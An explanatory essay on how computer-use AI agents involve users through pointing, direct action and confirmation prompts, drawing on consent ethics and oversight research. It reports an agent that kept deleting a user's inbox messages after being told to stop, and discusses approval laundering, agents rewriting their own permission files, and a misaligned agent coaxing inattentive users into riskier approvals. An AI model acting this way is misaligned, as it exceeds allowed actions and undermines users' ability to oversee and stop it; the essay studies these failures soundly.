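# Who decides when an AI assistant helps operate a computer: on-screen guidance, direct action and confirmation prompts

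## Pointing, acting and asking: how assistants involve the user

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person would, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. If a user asks for a flight to Hawaii, the agent opens a browser, clicks into the search box, types the destination and reads the results, with no special connection to the airline's systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer such agents. Other assistants also read the screen, but they mark the button for the user to click instead of clicking it themselves. Many computer-use agents ask the user's permission before taking some steps.

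The choice between these designs matters most for consequential actions, meaning those that are hard to undo or that affect money, data, access or other people. An agent that pays the wrong invoice or deletes a folder somebody else needed leaves lasting damage, whereas opening the wrong menu only wastes a second.

### The loop

Nearly every computer-use agent runs on the same cycle. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, describes it in four steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click, scroll or keystroke. The program carries out the action. It then sends the model a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats from the second step until the task ends.

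The model outputs text that names an action and gives a pair of coordinates, and the surrounding program converts the coordinates to pixels and performs the action. Gemini models give positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. On a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, a proposed click at (450, 120) becomes 450/1,000 × 1,440 = 648 pixels from the left edge and 120/1,000 × 900 = 108 pixels from the top. Newer Gemini models add an "intent" to each action, a line of explanation such as "Click the search box to type the destination."

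On every turn of the loop, the model proposes the next action as a line of text, which has no effect until the program acts on it. How the program handles that proposal determines how much the user is involved.

macOS confirms to a program that a click was sent, but not that it had any effect. Osaurus, a Mac app for running AI agents, therefore re-reads the screen after each action and records whether the view changed, the click produced no visible change, or the action failed. According to Osaurus' *Computer Use*, the app accepts an agent's report that it has finished only after a later reading of the screen has shown a change. Otherwise the agent gets one chance to check again, and a second unproven report ends the run as a failure. This catches clicks that missed, but not clicks that landed on the wrong thing, because those can change the screen too. For example, a list of files gets shorter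 even if the agent deletes the wrong ones.

### One task, four arrangements

Suppose a user wants to clear old files out of a folder their team shares. One file is a budget template that nobody has changed for three years but that a colleague opens every January.

An assistant can help in four ways. With on-screen guidance, it marks where to click or says what to press, and the user acts. With direct action, the assistant clicks and types without asking before each step. With confirmation prompts, it proposes an action and waits for the user to allow or deny it. With an automated check, a second AI system allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

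| Arrangement | Who chooses the step | Who performs it | What the user sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen guidance | The assistant | The user | A mark on the control, before anything changes |
| Direct action | The agent | The agent | The action as it happens, or only its result |
| Confirmation prompts | The agent | The agent, once the user allows it | A description of the proposed action |
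| Automated check | The agent | The agent, once the second system allows it | The result, or a notice that the check stopped the action |

With on-screen guidance, the assistant marks the "Date modified" heading, and the user clicks it to bring the oldest files to the top. The assistant then marks the first file, perhaps with an instruction to hold Shift and click the last one from 2023, and then marks Delete. Until the user presses Delete, every file is still there and the names of the selected files, including the template, are on the screen, though the user may not read them. The user performs every action, but the assistant chooses each step and may also have chosen the cutoff date for "old" files.

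Under direct action, the assistant makes the same clicks without pausing. A user who is watching sees a block of files turn blue and vanish, while one who is answering email in another window sees a message that the folder is tidy. OpenWork, a desktop app that lets an agent run Mac programs, comes close to pure direct action. Once the user has granted the two permissions that macOS requires, OpenWork's *Use desktop apps* is described as having "no additional chat or window approval prompts". The user can press Take over to pause the agent, Continue to hand control back, or Stop. These buttons give the user oversight, the ability to follow what an agent does and to correct or stop it, but only while the user is watching. Even then, a deletion takes less time than reaching for the button.

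Confirmation prompts pause the agent before the deletion. In Osaurus, the prompt is a card in the chat window that shows the app, the action, the control the agent will click and any text it will type. The agent's clock stops while the user decides. Pressing allow produces an approval, which is the recorded act of allowing an action, regardless of what the user understood by it. If the agent selected the files two steps earlier, a card that reads, in effect, "Finder, click, Delete" can be complete and accurate without naming the template. The user has to check the shared folder itself to see which files are selected.

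The card may also show a script instead of a click. Osaurus can hand work in Finder, the Mac's file manager, to a helper that writes a short program in AppleScript, Apple's automation language, because scripts are more reliable there than clicking. The user sees the script before it runs, which could be more informative than a button's name for someone who reads AppleScript.

With an automated check, the user may see nothing before the assistant acts. In Google's developer interface, the response that proposes an action may also include a verdict from what Google calls an internal safety system, which classes the action as allowed, blocked or requiring confirmation. An allowed action goes ahead immediately, while a blocked one should halt the run. The user is involved only when the verdict requires confirmation, so the automated check also determines when there will be a confirmation prompt.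 The developer's program is responsible for showing that prompt and honouring the answer. Anthropic has gone further and moved to automated checks by default.

These arrangements are often settings within a single product. Osaurus, for example, sorts actions into four kinds. Reading changes nothing and is always allowed. Navigating covers scrolling and switching apps, editing covers changes the user can review or undo, and consequential actions include sending, submitting, buying and deleting. The user picks a level of autonomy. On the default level, Balanced, the agent navigates by itself and asks before it edits or deletes. On Trusted, it asks only before consequential actions. On Autonomous, it doesn't ask about those either, except in sensitive apps such as Terminal or a password manager, which always require confirmation. On Read-only, it can look, scroll and switch apps, but Osaurus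 blocks all edits and consequential actions. A request to tidy a folder can therefore lead to a confirmation prompt, a deletion without one, or a blocked action, depending on a setting the user may have chosen weeks earlier.

### How guidance gets onto the screen

Drawing on top of another program is fairly simple. Flath's *Point and Talk* examines the open-source prototype of Clicky, a Mac assistant that answers spoken questions while a blue triangle moves across the screen to the relevant item. Clicky opens a transparent, full-screen window on each monitor, above everything else, including menus and pop-ups. A single setting makes each window ignore the mouse, so the program underneath receives the user's clicks as usual. The triangle is a picture inside Clicky's window, separate from the user's real cursor, which works as before.

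To work out where to point, Clicky captures each monitor, without its own windows, when the user releases the shortcut key. It shrinks each image to at most 1,280 pixels a side and sends it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with a transcript of the question and the last ten exchanges. Claude writes an answer and ends it with a tag giving the target's coordinates and a label of one to three words, such as "save button". While a voice reads the answer aloud, Clicky converts the coordinates. It scales them up from the shrunken image to the display, flips the vertical axis (because macOS measures height from the bottom of the screen and screenshots are measured from the top) and adds an offset for the monitor that holds the target. It then shifts the triangle slightly right and down so that it lands beside the button rather than over it.

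A pointing assistant and an acting agent do the same work until the last stage. Both turn a screenshot and a request into a position on the screen, where the assistant then draws something and the agent clicks.

The prototype doesn't run in a loop. It takes a screenshot when the user asks a question, points to a spot on the screen, and waits for the next question. Flath also notes that the triangle has no information about the app beneath it, so it stays in place if the page scrolls after the screenshot. The user has to ask again to have the triangle repositioned.

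Ourguide, a guidance tool for the whole desktop, works similarly. It highlights the next element to click and takes a new screenshot only when the user asks for the next step. Its maker, eshaangulati, explained in *Ourguide*, a post on the forum Hacker News, that agents at the time scored in the mid-50s per cent on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, and often identified the right action but clicked in the wrong place. Ourguide was therefore meant to be computer use "without the 'use'", with the user doing the clicking.

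This argument for guidance weakens as models improve, because an agent that stops misclicking no longer needs a user to prevent misclicks. An argument that still holds for better agents has to rest on something else the user contributes, such as knowing about the colleague who opens the template in January.

Leaving the click to the user also doesn't limit what the assistant sees. One commenter under the Ourguide post noted that the product's featured example was "How do I export my passwords?" and asked what would happen to a plain-text file of secrets left open during the session. When another commenter asked what data the tool extracts, eshaangulati replied that it first filters out personal information and then processes the image inside secure hardware, where even the company cannot read it. That may be a good answer to the privacy question, but the maker of an agent that acts directly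 could give the same one.

Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced a pointing feature called Highlights on 12 May 2025 for people who test early versions of Windows. It is part of Copilot Vision, which lets Copilot look at windows the user chooses to share. For instance, a user can share a settings window and ask Copilot to "show me how" to turn on the night light, and Copilot highlights the place to click. Microsoft writes on its current support page, "It will not click, enter text, or scroll on your behalf." An orange outline marks what the user is sharing, and Copilot stops observing when the user ends the session.

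The Clicky prototype that Flath studied only points, but the later product version can also click and start agents that work in the background. *Annotate*, a small Mac app whose maker wanted help learning the 3D program Blender, gives the user's existing agents tools for drawing arrows, labels and underlines, so an agent that already acts can also point. One tool may therefore switch between pointing and acting from one request to the next. Someone who learned Clicky when it only pointed has to find out that the newer version also clicks.

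### What current agents ask before they act

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a terminal, a text window where the user types commands. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes the agent's computer use, as of October 2026, as a research preview for macOS that is off until the user enables it. The first time the agent needs an app in a session, a prompt in the terminal lists the apps it needs, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and how many other apps will be hidden while it works. The user chooses "Allow for this session" or "Deny". Because the prompt appears in the same window where the user types, keyboard focus (which window or control receives the next key) becomes part of the design.

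When a user approves an app in Claude Code, the approval lasts for the session, and Anthropic describes no further prompt before each click. Finder carries an extra warning that it can read or write any file, so a user who allows Finder in order to sort a folder has also allowed the agent to delete files. Some limits apply whatever the user approves. The agent can view browsers and trading platforms but not click in them, and it can click in terminals and code editors but not type. It has full control of any other approved app.

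While the agent works, Claude Code hides apps that have not been approved but keeps the terminal visible so that the user can follow the session. It leaves the terminal out of the screenshots it sends to the model so that the session's own text does not feed back in. The user can stop the current action by pressing Esc from anywhere on the machine. Claude Code does not pass the key press on to other apps, so a prompt injection (instructions an attacker has planted in a page or document for the agent to obey) cannot cause Esc to dismiss a dialog.

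Most of this might never apply to the shared folder, because Claude Code tries the most precise tool first and uses the screen only for things that no other tool can reach. It can delete files with a shell command, a line of text that the computer executes directly. The agent would then have no reason to open Finder, so the app-by-app approvals would not apply, and the user would judge the command without seeing the folder.

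Google's newest agent, by contrast, lets the user do something else while it works. On 19 November 2026, the company gave its Gemini app for the Mac the ability to operate other programs, for paying subscribers in the United States. Google's announcement, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026), presents this as a way to save time on repetitive tasks. *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Gemini draws up a plan and can carry out dozens of actions in a background window. The user can watch the work live in a small pane in the chat and send corrections partway through.

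Friedman's safeguards, as quoted by Deutscher, let the user choose which apps Gemini can reach, watch it work, pause it, and "approve key actions before they happen". How much control that approval gives depends largely on which actions count as key. The promise that users can watch every step is also in tension with the background window, whose selling point is that nobody has to watch. Google also advertises a Task mode in its desktop app that runs chores in the background and lets the user "approve every action with one tap". That may be convenient, but it would take experiments to find out how much people read before they tap.

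Some details come only from a secondary report. In *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control*, Cross (2026) writes that an "Always allow" answer in Gemini carries over to later tasks, and that the backups it makes of files expire within 24 hours or at the next prompt. If so, the backup will be gone when the colleague looks for the template in January. Cross also reports that a test version of macOS on 16 November split the broad permission that such agents need into two, so that users can limit an agent to particular apps or folders, and added an indicator that shows when one app is controlling another.

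OpenAI's agents have changed quickly over the same months. In July 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Work, which Hale (2026) described in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work, an AI tool capable of handling workloads* as an autonomous relative of the ChatGPT chatbot for desktop, mobile and web. On 29 September it introduced Dots at its developer conference. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese edition of the conference recap, describes agents that can take on continuing roles. Deutscher reports that Dots can keep working while the user's computer is offline and can automate business processes such as procurement. On 16 November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced computer-use agents that work across the software of hospitals and clinics.

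An agent that runs while the user's machine is off cannot offer on-screen guidance, and any confirmation prompt must reach the user on another device or wait. Guidance is slower than such an agent because someone must be present for every click. Its supporters see that presence as the benefit, although a user can be present and still click whatever is highlighted without judging the step. Does guidance keep the user reading the screen, judging each step and approving it before it takes effect, and does it do so any better than a confirmation prompt or an agent that simply acts?

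## What makes a click a decision

When a user presses Allow, the computer's record of the press looks the same whether the user had just checked the list of files or was typing a message in another window. Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades, because a signature on a consent form looks the same whether or not the patient understood the operation. Much of the careful thinking about when a "yes" counts as consent therefore comes from medical ethics.

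### Approval, consent and oversight

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguished two meanings of "informed consent". In the first, a patient intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without being substantially controlled by others. In the second, consent is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system, such as a signed form, a witness or a day's wait.

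A person can authorise a procedure without giving legally valid consent, and vice versa. In one of their examples, Carol, who is nineteen, agrees to donate a kidney to her injured twin after long talks with the surgeons, but her authorisation has no legal force because nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery in her state. They also cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient who signed it did not.

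An approval on a computer resembles the signed form. Consent requires more: the user must give the approval intentionally, with adequate understanding, and free of deception or undue pressure. (Statutes define consent in their own ways. The meaning here is the moral one.)

In their encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* (1995), Beauchamp and Faden settle on a standard of adequate understanding: patients should understand the facts that a reasonable patient would need to choose among the alternatives. If consent required complete understanding, nobody would ever consent to anything, and if it required only a signature, it would lose its moral significance. They also cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 per cent of American doctors connected informed consent with the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things. A software designer who believes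 that a clear description on a confirmation card is enough makes the same mistake.

Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish authorising from going along. A patient who submits to a doctor's orders has assented without authorising anything. Someone who authorises an act hands over their authority to carry it out and knowingly takes on some responsibility for it. They can do this even if someone else suggested the act. This helps the case for on-screen guidance, because the user's click can still be a decision when the assistant chose the button.

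Consent applies to a particular act or set of acts, while oversight lasts for as long as the agent is working. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. They stress that putting a person in this role doesn't make the oversight reliable.

Approval and oversight can exist without each other. A user who watches Claude Code, ready to press Esc, has oversight of clicks that they never approved one by one. If a user approves a plan and then goes to lunch, they have no oversight until they return. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval checkpoints as one form of oversight, alongside live monitoring, review in batches and review with the help of other AI systems.

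Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what a person needs for oversight to do its job, which they take to be reducing risk. They arrived at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can take an action that makes a real difference.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to pick that action.
- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it through. Somebody whose job is so dull that their mind wanders may lack this.
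- **Fitting intentions:** they want to prevent the harm.

On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is morally responsible in this sense and also has the right aims.

### A five-part test

The two accounts overlap a good deal. Both require knowledge of the situation, some command over one's own actions, and the ability to bring about a different result. Combining them gives a working test for comparing assistants. A user has decided on an action if:

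- they could see what mattered;
- they understood the effect;
- they could refuse at a bearable cost;
- they meant this act;
- nobody deceived them.

The relevant information is what a reasonable user would need to know, which is much less than everything on the screen. In the earlier shared-folder example, this includes the names of the selected files and the fact that colleagues use them. A card that reads "Finder, click, Delete" contains neither. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a problem that agents add to the old ones with permission screens, since the action itself may not contain the information a person needs to judge it.

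Understanding is a separate condition because a person can see a fact without knowing what it means. A user may read the template's name but not know that deleting the template from a shared folder deletes it for everyone.

Refusal has to be a real option. Sterz and colleagues contrast pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work, with options that are real but unattractive. A Deny button that only makes the agent ask again until the user gives in falls between the two. The test includes the word "bearable" because almost every refusal has some drawback, if only the time it takes to do the job by hand. The timing of the question matters too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an opaque agent asks only after an irreversible act, the user is notified but has no control.

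There is some evidence that people notice when they lack a choice. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These findings concern how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.

People can mean to do something without thinking about it for long. Sterz and colleagues count a reflexive slap on a stop button as a real decision, and an office worker who has cleared out hundreds of folders may need only half a second to decide to delete a file. A quick click is therefore weak evidence that the user didn't mean it.

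The test does not require fitting intentions, because a decision can meet all five conditions and still be a bad one. A user who deletes the template to annoy a colleague has still decided to delete it. Good aims do matter for oversight, especially when other people bear the consequences.

All five are matters of degree. Faden and Beauchamp ask for substantial rather than full understanding, and Sterz and colleagues let the required amount vary with context. Emptying a shared folder needs far more understanding than opening a menu, which needs hardly any.

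### Five cases

| Case | Could see what mattered | Understood the effect | Could refuse | Meant this act | Not deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keystroke meant for another window lands on "Allow" | Perhaps for an instant | No | Not in time | No | Yes |
| A user clicks where the arrow points without reading | Yes | No | Yes | The click, at least | Yes |
| A user reads and approves a plan, and the agent makes forty clicks | What the plan listed | As far as the plan went | Yes, at the start | The plan | Yes |
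| A user sets a rule in advance | The kind of action | In general terms | Yes, when setting it | The rule | Yes |
| A careful user is deceived about the effect | No | No | Yes, but saw no reason to | A different act | No |

The simplest case is a stray keystroke. A user is pressing Enter to finish a line of text when a prompt appears, and the key press answers it. The program records a valid approval from the right person, but the user did not consent, because they did not intend to authorise anything.

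The user who follows the arrow is harder to classify. They meant to click, and the file names were on the screen, but if they never read the names, they did not decide to delete the template. They may instead have decided to trust the assistant with the tidying. Faden and Beauchamp note that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all the decisions about treatment, but such a patient knows what they are handing over. Similarly, a user who has thought, "I'll do whatever it tells me, and I'll answer for the result," has authorised the assistant broadly, rather than just gone along with it by clicking something because it was glowing.

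With the approved plan, the user decides before any of the clicks. If the plan lists thirty-eight files by name, and the user reads the list, strikes out the template and approves the rest, the user has decided on thirty-seven deletions, even though the agent performs them. Asking again at each click would add forty interruptions and probably no new information. The *Singapore Consensus* also starts from the problem that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

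A user who approves a vaguer plan decides less of what the agent does. "Remove outdated files" leaves the agent to choose what counts as outdated, so the user who approves it has not decided about the template. The agent may also depart from the plan. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a single request can set off a cascade of smaller actions, with retries and fallbacks, across several services and other AI agents. The user who approved the request may not know about any of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This saves time, but it also means that developers who approve the plan are approving whatever the agent does next.

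A rule made in advance extends one decision even further, to actions that nobody has thought of yet. "Never delete files that other people own" protects the template without a click from the user in January, and "Always allow deletions" exposes it without one. With either rule, the user has made a decision about a kind of action and won't see any particular instance before the rule applies.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how people use such rules. Each of 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assistant's assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or denied every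 action. Another decided only on the actions that an AI model passed to them. The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask" rules, which postpone the decision, so most of these users had put off the choices the rules were supposed to settle. When prompted, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. Overall, this group stopped about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group that was asked to approve each action separately.

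Some of those approvals were probably real decisions. Yan counts any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if the user welcomed it. One such action was calling the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 rule-setters who were asked about it said yes. The comparison between groups is also imperfect, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rule-setting group. Still, users can set a rule without deciding much, and most of these users chose the option that decided nothing.

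A user can read the card, think about it and approve an action, yet still be deceived about what will happen. A button labelled "Archive" might delete the files, or the program might run a different command from the one it displayed. Research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* calls the second trick "approval laundering" and shows that the action a user approves can differ from the one that is executed. An honest labelling error would leave the user equally ignorant, but the test treats deception separately because the deceiver has steered the outcome and bears much of the responsibility for it.

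In the cases of the stray keystroke, the unread arrow and the false label, the user pressed the button without deciding what happened next. With the detailed plan and the "never" rule, the user made the decision and the agent or the software carried it out. Clicking is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for deciding.

### The argument for guidance

Supporters of on-screen guidance can accept all this and still hold that making people click is a good way of getting them to decide. Set out step by step, their argument runs:

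1. Nothing happens unless the user clicks.
2. A person who must click reads what is there.
3. A person who reads can judge the step.
4. A click made after judging is consent.

If all four are true, guidance gives every action the user's consent, and an agent that acts directly cannot match that.

The claim that nothing happens without a click is the only one about software rather than people, and whether it is true depends on how the tool is built. It is true by design if the tool, like Microsoft's Copilot Vision, cannot act on the computer. Even if the model badly misreads the request, it can give bad advice about the folder but cannot change it.

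In other tools, whether the user decides depends on a setting. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a workspace for scientific computing with built-in coding agents. On the "assist" setting, an agent answers questions and proposes changes, and the user applies them. On "approve", the default, the agent makes changes and runs commands itself. It can do this without confirmation inside the user's project folders, but must ask before it changes anything elsewhere or submits a job. The developers applied this rule to the rest of the user's home directory because the agent could otherwise change its own permissions by editing its configuration file. The setting would then offer little assurance.

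Merely telling the agent to wait is weaker still. Yan recounts how a safety researcher instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but nothing in the software enforced the instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

The other three premises are claims about what people do, and only observation can settle them. A person who must click has to look at the mark, but may look at nothing else. A person who reads "Empty Trash" can judge that action only if they know what is in the trash. Someone who judges carefully may still be relying on a false label or feel that they have no choice, and in either case the click fails the test even though they judged first.

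Small failure rates at each stage compound. Suppose that users read the screen before 90 per cent of guided clicks, that they judge the step in 80 per cent of those cases, and that 90 per cent of those judgements rest on honest guidance and a real choice. The share of guided clicks that amount to consent is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent. These figures are invented, but real rates would have to be multiplied in the same way.

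The same four premises also support confirmation prompts. If "Allow" replaces the highlighted button, the argument works equally well for every action the prompt covers. To favor guidance over prompts, the argument must therefore identify a difference that makes people read or judge more. One possible difference is that the user of a guided tool is looking at the folder itself, while the user of a prompt may be looking at a card about the folder. Another is that performing a task keeps a person's mind on it. Without such a difference, evidence that people approve prompts carelessly also counts against guidance.

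### Does a simple approval change the risk?

The opposing view is that a human click can add almost nothing. Its usual source is *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which ranks agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and gets the agent's help on request. A collaborator plans and works with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can watch and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, adopts these levels and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles.

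Confirmation prompts belong at the approver level. On-screen guidance is awkward to place. It resembles the operator level because the user performs every action, but Feng and colleagues' operator also does the long-term planning. A user who asks a pointing assistant how to clear out a folder, and follows the arrows to the end, has left the planning to the assistant. At each step, the user decides only whether to follow the arrow, much as an approver does.

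Feng and colleagues wrote that if a user can enable an approver-level agent to generate revenue "with a simple approval", its risks are similar to those of a fully autonomous one. They were criticising AI companies' safety frameworks, some of which treat an agent as more dangerous once it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own money. An agent that needs one approval would not meet that threshold, yet would be nearly as capable in practice. The argument is convincing when the user wants the outcome, since requiring a fraudster to press Allow, for example, does not make the fraudster's agent any safer.

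Ou (2026), in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, makes a much broader claim. Ou quotes the sentence without the words about revenue, and concludes that because users tire, requiring approval for each action is no more secure than requiring no approval. Ou treats the user as a safeguard against the agent's mistakes, so the question is how many of them the user catches.

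Suppose an agent proposes *h* harmful actions a month and the user, when asked for approval, stops a fraction *c* of them. Then *h* × (1 − *c*) harmful actions take effect each month, compared with *h* if the agent acts without asking. The two designs carry about the same risk only if *c* is close to zero.

In Yan's experiment, the people who approved every action stopped 59.6 per cent of the overreach. They probably stopped a larger share of the unwanted overreach, because some of the extra actions were welcome. Approval worked far less well in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, where 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6 per cent of the time.

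Ou's claim is therefore false as a general rule, though nearly true in some settings. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify what caused their different results. Yan's participants faced seven overreaching actions out of eighteen, all described in everyday language, in sessions of about eleven minutes, while Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command during coding work. Users' impressions also don't reliably show how effective their approvals are, since Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that allowed the most overreaching actions.

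An agent's assigned level doesn't show whether a user's click is a decision either. Feng and colleagues propose finding the level by running the agent on test tasks with more and more help from a user until it succeeds. This measures how much the agent needs the user, but not how often the user would stop it. They do raise "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at the approver level, and they say a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

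*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes checking whether approvals are a formality. If they are, the agent is in practice operating at a higher level of autonomy than its settings or the company's policy state. The evidence includes how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them the consequences. Evaluators can also plant proposals with important errors, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers notice.

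An assistant that points to where the user should click needs the same check, and its ordinary records would be even less help. A user who declines to follow an arrow has no Deny button to press. They just don't click, which looks the same in the records as pausing to read or leaving the desk. An evaluator would have to point the arrow at the wrong file in a copy of the folder and count how many people delete that file.

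## Reading the screen: what markers and moving agents do to attention

The second premise of the argument for guidance is that a person who must click reads what is there. Anyone who clicks a highlighted button has almost certainly looked at the button, but may not have read the rest of the screen. In the shared folder, the arrow points to Delete, but the user also has to read the list, because what matters is the name of one file in it.

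Attentional tunnelling means looking only at what is marked or moving and missing the rest of the screen. It can occur both with an assistant that points, because it adds marks, and with an agent that acts directly, because it adds motion. Tunnelling can happen on the first click, unlike habituation, which is the decline in attention to a prompt that has appeared many times without consequence.

### Finding the tank and missing the bomb

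Much of the evidence on markers comes from military research, because engineers were adding symbols to pilots' view of the world long before they were added to desktops. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested a simulated helmet display, a see-through visor that adds symbols to whatever the wearer is looking at. Sixteen people, half Army personnel and half civilians, sat in a small room whose walls showed hilly terrain and searched the terrain for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines.

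An arrow on the display pointed towards each tank and half the mines, and turned into a marker once the target came into view. Soldiers and the other mines had no mark. The marks were always correct. While searching, participants also had to watch a bar fill up and press a button within five seconds of it passing a line.

On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, close to a tank or a soldier. The device never had a mark. Yeh and colleagues told participants to prioritize it over the other targets, and gave it stronger contrast with the background so that it would stand out. Participants could report only one object per trial.

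The marks made people much faster. In the cleanest comparison, people found marked mines far sooner than unmarked mines that looked the same, and just as accurately. They also found nearly every tank and soldier. But they found the nuclear device 72 per cent of the time when it appeared near an unmarked soldier, and only 53 per cent of the time near a marked tank. A tank also looks different from a soldier, so the mark may not account for the whole gap. People who spotted the device beside a marked tank did so slightly faster than they spotted marked tanks in general, so the device wasn't hard to see.

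The mark may have narrowed what people noticed as they searched, or it may just have ended the search early. An unmarked soldier took longer to find, which left more time to come across the device. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but both apply to a highlighted button. A user who sees at once where to click doesn't have to read the screen to find the right control, and so loses the chance to notice the template on the way.

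Yeh and colleagues also varied where the marker appeared. Half the participants saw it directly over the target, as with a highlighted button, and half saw it in a fixed part of the display, where it showed only that the target was somewhere in view. People who saw the marker over the target were better at finding the nuclear device beside an unmarked soldier. The same trend beside a marked tank was too weak to count as a finding. However, this group was less accurate at telling friend from foe, which depended on the direction the tank or soldier was facing. Yeh and colleagues could not explain the lower accuracy, though they had warned that a marker might cover details people need. Clicky's offset triangle at least avoids covering the label.

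In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, the marks were right either every time or 75 per cent of the time. People noticed unexpected, unmarked targets more often when the marks were less reliable. This suggests a drawback for on-screen guidance: as an assistant's marks become more accurate, users have less reason to look elsewhere.

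In the same experiment, half the participants steered through the terrain while the others watched a route that somebody else had steered. This is similar to the difference between a guided user and a person watching an agent. Steering did not directly affect how much people trusted the display.

The direction of the effect seems likely to carry over to a desktop, because a highlighted button shares the features that seem to matter: it correctly marks one thing, something more important nearby is unmarked, and responding to the mark ends the search. The figures of 53 and 72 per cent seem unlikely to carry over, because the tasks differ. The desktop is easier in some respects, since the window fits in front of the user, its contents have printed names, and there is usually no bar to watch and no time limit. But Yeh and colleagues' participants had a large advantage over a user tidying a folder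 in knowing exactly what the important object looked like and that it came first. The user may not know that the template matters, or even that it exists.

### Highlights on ordinary screens

Experiments with ordinary software are scarcer and show milder effects. Wu and Feit (2024), in *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks*, tracked the eyes of 28 people who were monitoring four simulated delivery drones. In about half of the cases where something went wrong with a drone, the relevant icon turned yellow. People looked at highlighted icons sooner than at the others, after about a second on average, but no more often and for no longer. Some had looked away within four seconds.

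Wu and Feit also stopped the task at random moments to ask about the state of the drones, such as each one's altitude. The answers could have shown whether highlighting one drone makes people know less about the other three, but the paper doesn't include the scores.

Highlighting doesn't seem to narrow readers' attention much either. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) cites an experiment in which readers paid attention to important words even when they weren't highlighted, and the highlights made no significant difference to what readers remembered. Their task was to read, though, whereas someone tidying a folder wants to get rid of files and reads only as much as that seems to require.

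A search of research preprints turned up no experiment that measured what people miss elsewhere on the screen when a tutorial overlay or an AI assistant marks a control. Such work may exist in journals or under older names for these tools. For now, the evidence that a correct highlight can make a user miss something important comes mainly from studies in which people searched for tanks and nuclear devices.

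### Sixteen manipulative web pages

Manipulative web pages are a good test of reading, because a user who doesn't read them loses something. These pages use tricks that designers call dark patterns, such as a box ticked in advance, a question with a double negative or an extra item in the shopping cart. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built sixteen mock shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one such trick. They compared agents working alone, people working alone and people supervising an agent.

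In the first phase, six agents attempted all sixteen tasks. They often avoided a trick without seeming to recognise it, for instance by choosing the first reasonably priced product and so passing over the one with the emotional sales pitch. Two agents noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, but left it ticked because the task didn't require them to change it. The most careful agent was OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent from 2025, which avoided eleven of the tricks by itself and stopped to ask the user on the other five.

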